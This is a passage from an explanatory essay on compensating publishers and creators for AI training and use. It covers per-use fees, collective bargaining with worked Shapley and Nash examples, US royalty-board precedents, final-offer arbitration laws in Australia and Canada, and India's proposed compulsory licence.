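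Publishers also need a reliable count. The developer's logs are the obvious source, but the developer saves money if the logs omit some uses, at least when it pays for each use separately. *News publishers expand AI coalition as legal fights* (Entangled Text, 2026) reports that SPUR, a coalition of news publishers, has proposed a standard for AI agents to report their use and citation of articles to the publisher. Under the Yahoo licence, an undercount would matter less to Yahoo, because the total depends on revenue and the counts only determine how it is divided.

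A single set of rules may suit some publishers better than others. *What's a Credit Worth?* shows that when a company offers everyone the same contract, the sellers with the best alternatives, often the most distinctive ones, leave first. The collective lets its members leave from one month to the next, and they remain free to make their own deals, according to John Boyden, its head of partnerships (quoted in Veseling, 2026, *RSL's AI-use compensation plan for news*). This flexibility has little downside for members, but Yahoo can't be sure which publishers its fee will cover next year.

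The agreement does not yet prove that AI companies will accept such licences. Yahoo is also a publisher, and Veseling lists it among those the collective already represented in April 2026. A licence with a company that had not helped to promote the scheme would be stronger evidence.

### Answers that need no lookup

A charge per use pays nothing when the model answers from what it learned in training. If someone asks how a bill becomes law, a model that has read thousands of newspaper explainers can reply without retrieving any of them. A log of retrievals would also not capture the general improvement that newspapers brought to the Norwegian models.

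A charge per retrieval can even give a developer a reason to retrieve less. Suppose each retrieval costs a cent, and the developer has a lawful copy of the archive that it may train on for free. It could then avoid the fee on later questions about the most requested articles by training the model to memorize them. News publishers are partly protected by frequent updates, since a model can't have been trained on this morning's election results. An encyclopedia or a publisher of old recipes has much less protection.

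Owners could charge for training separately. RSL Collective's *The RSL 1.0 Standard*, written evidence to a House of Lords committee, describes machine-readable terms that let a website license training, AI summaries and ordinary search on different conditions. But developers may not agree to pay the price a website posts for training, and the Yahoo licence covers only using content in AI answers.

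Pachal (2026), in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, argues that there should be a separate fee for the library behind the answers. One option is to combine a fixed payment or a share of revenue for training with a charge for each later use. Suppose a developer with $10 million in revenue pays 2 percent of it for training and a cent for each of 5 million retrievals. The owners get $200,000 for training and $50,000 for use. If the developer trains the model to answer without half of those retrievals, the payment for use falls to $25,000, but the payment for training stays the same.

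## Collective licensing and officially set rates

When owners of similar archives sell separately, each is paid only for what one more archive adds, but if they sell together, they can charge for the value of the whole group.

Suppose four newspapers cover the same region, and a developer's model scores 4 points higher when trained on any one of their archives, 7 points higher with any two, and 9 points higher with any three or all four. Each point is worth $1 million, and nobody has an outside option. Each archive's leave-one-out value is zero because the other three produce the same score without it. If each newspaper bargains alone and expects the other three to sign, its archive adds no gain to split, so its Nash price is also zero. The table shows what happens when some newspapers bargain as one seller and the rest sign separately.

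| Papers bargaining together | Points lost if they refuse | Price for the group | Price per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | 2 | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| 3 | 5 | $2.5 million | $0.83 million |
| 4 | 9 | $4.5 million | $1.125 million |

Each new member raises the price that all the others receive. But if the talks stall, a newspaper that leaves the group can offer the developer its first archive, worth $4 million, and expect $2 million for it, which is more than its share of the group price. The other three are left with $2.5 million between them. A joint refusal is therefore a credible threat only if members can't easily leave.

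Selling together also does little when the developer has a good replacement. If free text would supply 8 of the 9 points, the four papers and the developer split only the gain from the remaining point, and each paper gets $125,000. Even a very large group of English-language websites might be in this position, since researchers found almost no general loss from leaving out every site that blocks AI crawlers.

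### An intermediary that sells for everyone

To counter the originality penalty, in which a powerful buyer discourages original creators the most, Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that sells everyone's new work to the AI company as one seller. It works in six steps:

1. It calculates how much effort each creator should make for the total gain to be as large as possible.
2. It offers each creator a price per unit of effort equal to what the last unit adds at that level, so the creator chooses that level voluntarily.
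3. It calculates the surplus, which is the value of the work to the company minus the creators' costs, the intermediary's running costs and what everyone could earn elsewhere.
4. It bargains with the company over how to split the surplus.
5. It adds a lump sum to the company's bill, or subtracts one, so that each side ends up with its agreed share. A unit price combined with a lump sum is called a *two-part tariff*.
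6. It divides the creators' share among them, again by adjusting each one's pay with a lump sum.

The company would not accept the unit price alone. In the earlier example of an original creator, a unit of effort was worth 1 to the company, and the best level of effort was one unit, which cost the creator 0.5. With ten such creators, the company would get work worth 10 and pay 10 for it, so it would lose money if it also had to cover the intermediary's running costs of 1. Under the two-part tariff, the surplus is 10 − 5 − 1 = 4, and an equal split gives the company 2 and each creator 0.2. The company pays 8 in total. The intermediary keeps 1 for its running costs, and each creator gets 0.7, which covers the 0.5 cost of effort and the 0.2 share of the surplus.

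When the company bought from each creator separately, it made 2.5 and each creator gained only 0.125, so it would rather bypass the intermediary. The plan therefore needs creators to refuse to sell individually, or a law that prevents them from doing so. Dai and colleagues leave open whether membership would have to be compulsory.

The weights in the last step are modelled on the Aumann–Shapley value, a 1974 extension of the Shapley value to continuous quantities. The intermediary imagines everyone's effort growing together from zero to its full level, rather than adding creators one at a time, and sums what each creator's effort contributes to the surplus along the way. Work that follows a common trend contributes less as more of it accumulates, so original creators get larger shares.

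All of this assumes that the intermediary knows how original each creator is, how much effort each one makes, what everyone could earn elsewhere and what the work is worth to the company. In a real market, sellers don't know what their work is worth to the company. Suppose the company persuades the intermediary that a unit of effort is worth 0.8 instead of 1. The intermediary then asks each creator for 0.8 units and calculates a surplus of 2.2. Each creator's gain falls from 0.2 to 0.11, and the company's profit rises from 2 to 2.7.

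So joint bargaining alone does not give sellers the information they lack. Dai and colleagues call their design a benchmark rather than a finished policy, and consider getting honest information a central difficulty. A large collective might, though, be able to pay for trial runs and expert advice that a single newspaper could not afford.

### The organisations publishers are building

Publishers have started to organise, though few of the new bodies can bargain in the way these examples require. The Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition (SPUR) began in February 2026 with the *Guardian*, the *Financial Times*, the *Telegraph*, the BBC and Sky News. More than 40 members joined in October, including the *New York Times*, the *Atlantic* and the *Economist*, as Tobitt (2026) reports in *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*. The coalition is writing technical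 standards and a licensing framework, but the Reuters Institute explains that it does not license anything itself and its members make their own deals. The *New York Times*, for example, licenses its articles to Amazon and is suing OpenAI.

The Really Simple Licensing collective, which Yahoo signed with in November, sells a blanket licence to all its members' content. But publishers can withdraw particular content at any time and stay out of particular licences, so a developer facing a joint refusal could try to negotiate separate deals with individual members.

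Danish publishers have come closest to negotiating as a single group. The Danish Press Publications Collective Management Organisation, set up in 2021, represents almost the entire Danish news industry, including the public broadcaster. It has interim agreements with Google, Bing and three smaller search engines for the snippets they show, although it and Google still disagree about the final price. It has had much less success with AI training. Its chief executive, Karen Rønde, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI and Google do not dispute having trained on Danish articles but will not pay. By May 2026 no Danish news organisation had a deal with OpenAI, and the collective had sued OpenAI.

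The Danish publishers did what the four papers in the example did, and the developers still walked away. This was probably because the articles were already in the training data, so the publishers could withhold only new articles and a promise not to sue.

Competition law also limits what a group can do, because it normally prohibits rivals from agreeing on a price. In 1979, however, the US Supreme Court ruled in a case brought by the broadcaster CBS that the blanket licences of ASCAP and BMI, which license songs for public performance, were not automatically illegal price-fixing. One point in the societies' favour was that composers remained free to license their songs individually. That freedom makes a collective easier to defend in court, but it also weakens the collective's bargaining position because buyers can try to make deals with its members directly.

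A group that wanted to negotiate collectively and bind its members to refuse a deal would need more protection. Dai and colleagues think this probably requires an antitrust exemption, which most existing US licensing schemes set up by Congress have. The White House has asked Congress to consider one for AI licensing. SPUR's decision to work on standards and leave prices to its members looks safer for now.

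### How royalty judges used the Shapley value

Under a *compulsory licence*, anyone who pays the official rate may use a work, even if its owner refuses. In the United States, one such licence lets streaming services copy and distribute songs (the words and notes), which songwriters and music publishers own. The services negotiate separately with record labels for the recordings. If publishers and services can't agree on a rate for songs, the three judges of the Copyright Royalty Board set it, normally for five years.

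To set royalty rates for 2018 to 2022, the judges relied largely on Shapley models. The players in these models were whole branches of the industry, so nobody had to estimate the value of individual songs. According to the judges' decision in the Federal Register (2019), an economist first estimates what streaming earns and subtracts every player's non-royalty costs. The Shapley value divides the remaining surplus among the players. The economist then calculates the royalties that would give each player enough to cover its costs plus its share of the surplus.

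The difficult part is deciding who the players are. Suppose streaming produces a surplus of $90 that requires a song, a recording and at least one streaming service. Here is how the Shapley value divides it:

| Players in the model | Publishers and labels together | Streaming services together |
|---|---|---|
| One combined owner, one service | $45 | $45 |
| Publishers, labels, one service | $60 | $30 |
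| Publishers, labels, two competing services | $75 | $15 |
| Publishers, labels, three competing services | $81 | $9 |

Leslie Marx, the economist for Spotify, treated all interactive streaming services as a single service, and in one version also merged the publishers with the labels. Marx did this to offset the copyright owners' market power. Richard Watt, for the publishers and songwriters, instead modelled three competing services. Watt argued that averaging over all the orders already removes an essential supplier's power to hold out for more, so there was no need to strengthen the services as well. The judges pointed out that Watt had once merged buyers in the same way in an article about radio, and that Joshua Gans, the copyright owners' other expert, had done so in an Australian case.

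Gans simplified the calculation by assuming that publishers and labels should make equal profits, because a stream needs both a song and a recording. Labels have higher costs, so they need higher royalties to make the same profit. Gans calculated that they should get $2.50 for every dollar paid to publishers. Under the headline rates at the time, they got about $5.70.

Most of the percentages are blacked out in the published decision, but it shows that Watt's model gave copyright owners a larger share of revenue than Marx's. Both models put total royalties below what the services were paying, and all three economists found that publishers should get more relative to labels. To set a range, the judges took Marx's highest figure for total royalties as the bottom and Watt's lowest as the top. Combining these with the experts' ratios gave a rate for songs between 11.8 and 18.3 percent of the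 services' revenue. The judges chose 15.1 percent, up from 10.5.

The streaming services appealed. In *Johnson v. Copyright Royalty Board* (2020), the United States Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit allowed the Board's judges to combine parts of different experts' models, because they had explained why they found those parts reliable. The court did not decide whether Shapley models are a good way to set royalties, and it noted that courts are "particularly deferential" about technical rates. But it sent the decision back on other grounds. The Board's judges had not given the services a chance to respond before removing a cap that protected them from rising label fees, and had not properly explained why they rejected an earlier settlement as a guide. In July 2022, the Board's judges kept the 15.1 percent rate and restored the earlier terms for the part linked to label fees,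 according to the trade publication Hits Daily Double.

The Cato Institute has sharply criticised the whole approach. One objection is that adding or merging players changes the results, as the table shows. Another uses Gans's example of one left glove and two right gloves, where a matching pair is worth $1. The Shapley value gives each owner of a right glove about 17 cents, although in a real market one of them would sell a glove and the other would get nothing. This second objection is weaker for training data, because a developer with a blanket licence can use two similar archives together.

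Another objection is that the judges worked out fair shares for publishers, labels and services but could set only the publishers' rate, so labels could still charge as much as services would pay. This objection would apply equally to AI, because a board that set a rate for books and newspapers would have no control over what developers paid for chips or exclusive data.

The economists who built the music models could also assume that publishers were essential, because there is no song streaming without songs. An AI royalty board couldn't assume the same of newspapers, because a language model trained without them still works. Someone would have to measure how much worse it is. Experiments that remove whole categories of text from the training data, like Norway's, could supply that figure. The board could then treat newspapers, book publishers and developers as players, though the experts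 would surely argue over whether to count developers as one player or several.

The legal standard could matter more than the model. In the 2018–2022 case, the law required the judges to seek a fair return for owners and a fair income for users, among other aims. In cases begun since October 2018, they must instead seek the rate a willing buyer and a willing seller would have agreed on. If courts let developers train for free, a willing buyer would pay almost nothing, and a board applying that standard to AI might have to set a rate close to zero. Dai and colleagues add that a board can use ordinary consumer prices as a guide while people still buy the work for themselves, but would lose that guide if AI companies became the work's main customers.

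### Final-offer arbitration

A government can also let the parties negotiate, with an arbitrator to set the rate if they fail to agree. If the arbitrator tends to split the difference, each side has a reason to exaggerate. In *final-offer arbitration*, each side submits one figure and the arbitrator must pick one of the two, so an extreme demand is likely to lose.

In final-offer arbitration, the two offers come closer together when the parties can better predict the arbitrator's own estimate. Suppose both think that estimate is equally likely to be anything from $2 million to $6 million, and the arbitrator picks the nearer offer. If neither side minds risk, the developer's best offer is $2 million and the publisher's is $6 million. If good evidence narrowed the range to $3.5–4.5 million, the offers would be only $1 million apart. Without a reliable estimate of what the data is worth, the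 offers will be far apart, and the arbitrator will be about equally likely to pick either.

Australia wrote this procedure into its news bargaining code in 2021. Once the government designates a platform, the platform must bargain with news publishers, and an arbitrator chooses between the final offers if they can't agree. Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week before the law passed. The threat of designation then led Google and Facebook to sign deals with many publishers, and the government designated neither. But in March 2024 Meta said it would not renew its deals. That December the government announced plans for a charge on large platforms, which they could reduce by paying publishers.

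Canada's Online News Act, passed in 2023, also provides for final-offer arbitration. Meta responded by removing news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year to a single collective, and in 2024 the regulator exempted the company from bargaining for five years.

Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) cites the two laws as evidence that parliaments can pass bargaining codes. They are weaker evidence that such codes hold up, since Meta avoided Canada's by dropping news from its platforms. Both laws deal with news that platforms show or link to. A version for AI training would have to cover models that developers have already trained, perhaps abroad. Otherwise, developers could avoid it by leaving the legislating country's newspapers out of future training data.

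### India's proposed licence

In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed a compulsory licence for AI training, which would let developers train on every work they can lawfully access in return for royalties, as Live Law's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works* reports. The committee rejected both the free exception that large technology companies wanted and the voluntary licensing that creators preferred, according to the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025).

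Owners would not be able to opt out. According to AI Spectrum India, a government-appointed committee would set the rates, which courts could review, and developers would start paying only once they earned money from a model. A new central body would collect the royalties and distribute them through copyright societies. According to the law firm Intepat's *AI Training and Copyright in India*, Nasscom, the technology industry's trade association, dissented as a member of the committee that proposed the scheme. It asked for an exception that would let developers train on works for free unless the owners opted out.

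None of this is law, and progress has stalled. The committee promised a second paper by February 2026 but had not produced it by October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). Meanwhile, the Delhi High Court ruled in the news agency ANI's case against OpenAI, the first Indian decision on whether training a language model infringes copyright. Srinivas and Vinu (2026) call it a narrow escape for OpenAI in *Not Memory, Just Retrieval*. The court held that developing language models would become unviable if training required licences from many sources, according to Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*. Thyagarajan presents this as a disagreement with the committee, but a single blanket licence is meant to solve that problem, so the stronger objection to the proposal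 would have to be about the price.

The general idea also has support outside India. According to Brookings, a European Parliament study recommends a licence with royalties set by a regulator. A House of Lords committee in Britain would rather strengthen ordinary licensing and rule out any exception for training.

### One rate for unequal works

An official rate per word or per work pays too much for some archives and too little for others. Suppose three archives of equal size add $10 million, $4 million and $1 million to a developer's profits. If the rate gives owners half of the average value, each gets $2.5 million. Negotiating alone for half of their own archive's value, the first owner could have expected $5 million and the third only $0.5 million.

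If owners can opt out, the first will leave. The rate for the other two then falls to $1.25 million, so the second, which could get $2 million alone, leaves too. Only the least valuable archive remains. India's committee would prevent this by letting no one opt out, but the first owner would then get less than it could alone. Brookings prefers an opt-out system, which would protect owners like the first but could end up covering mainly the work that developers want least.

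Music services partly avoid this problem by paying according to how often people play each song. Nothing in training corresponds to a play count, so a board would have to base payments on the volume of data or on flawed attribution scores.

### Dividing the money inside

The same difficulty arises inside a collective, where wrong scores, copied data and split archives move money from one member to another. Large publishers also have more say over the rules than small ones. If the members are publishers, their writers may receive none of the money.

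Even finding the people to pay is hard. In 2021, streaming services gave the new US body that collects song royalties $424 million they had been unable to match to songwriters and publishers, even though listeners had chosen the songs by name. A collective for training data would also have to trace the owners of old forum posts and unsigned web articles.

### The cost of running the system

The streaming case began in January 2016, but the Copyright Royalty Board did not publish its *Determination of Royalty Rates and Terms for Making and Distributing Phonorecords* (2023) until August 2023, seven months after the five-year period it covered had ended. AI models change much faster than streaming did, so a rate based on evidence from 2016 would have been useless for the models of 2023.

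Administrative costs can also take up much of a small payment. In the earlier example of 200,000 books, dividing the books' whole value equally gave $138 per book. If a collective won half of that and spent $30 per book checking ownership and making payments, authors would receive $39 per book.

### Small and foreign creators

Compulsory schemes can exclude some creators through their rules on who gets paid. According to *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments*, the Indian proposal would let developers use every lawfully accessed work but would pay only for registered ones. Publishers with lawyers would register their catalogues, but a blogger or an illustrator might never hear of the register and would still lose the right to refuse. Foreign creators would be in the same position. The registration rule would probably face a legal challenge, because the Berne Convention, the main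 international copyright treaty, forbids countries to make foreign authors' rights depend on formalities such as registration.

Voluntary schemes also leave out some publishers. Brookings finds that local newspapers, Indigenous media and publishers in languages other than English are effectively absent from AI licensing, and recommends that the law require their inclusion. Collectives could help cover foreign work by agreeing to collect for one another's members, as national music societies already do. Really Simple Licensing is seeking similar agreements with national press collectives.

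### What small developers would pay

A joint seller or an official rate can also keep new developers out of the market. If the four newspapers charged every developer the $4.5 million that a large one would pay, a start-up that expected to earn $1 million from their archives would have to do without them. A minimum fee has a similar effect. At $1 million, it would take half the revenue of a developer that brings in $2 million, while a 2 percent royalty would cost that developer $40,000.

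India's plan to charge nothing until a model makes money would help start-ups even more, but it would also help a rich company that gives its model away to win customers. The royalty judges had already faced this problem with streaming services that offered cheap student and family plans, and they kept a minimum payment per subscriber for most subscriptions.

Revenue is harder to define when a service sells music in a bundle with other products. The judges first defined music revenue as the bundle's price minus the ordinary price of everything else in it. The owners objected that this was like concluding that an ice cream is worth six cents because one costs $1.00 and two cost $1.06. The judges changed the definition, but the appeals court sent that change back too, because the judges had not shown they had the authority to make it so late. A royalty board would face the same problem, with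 far more money at stake, if a developer sold its AI model as part of an office suite.
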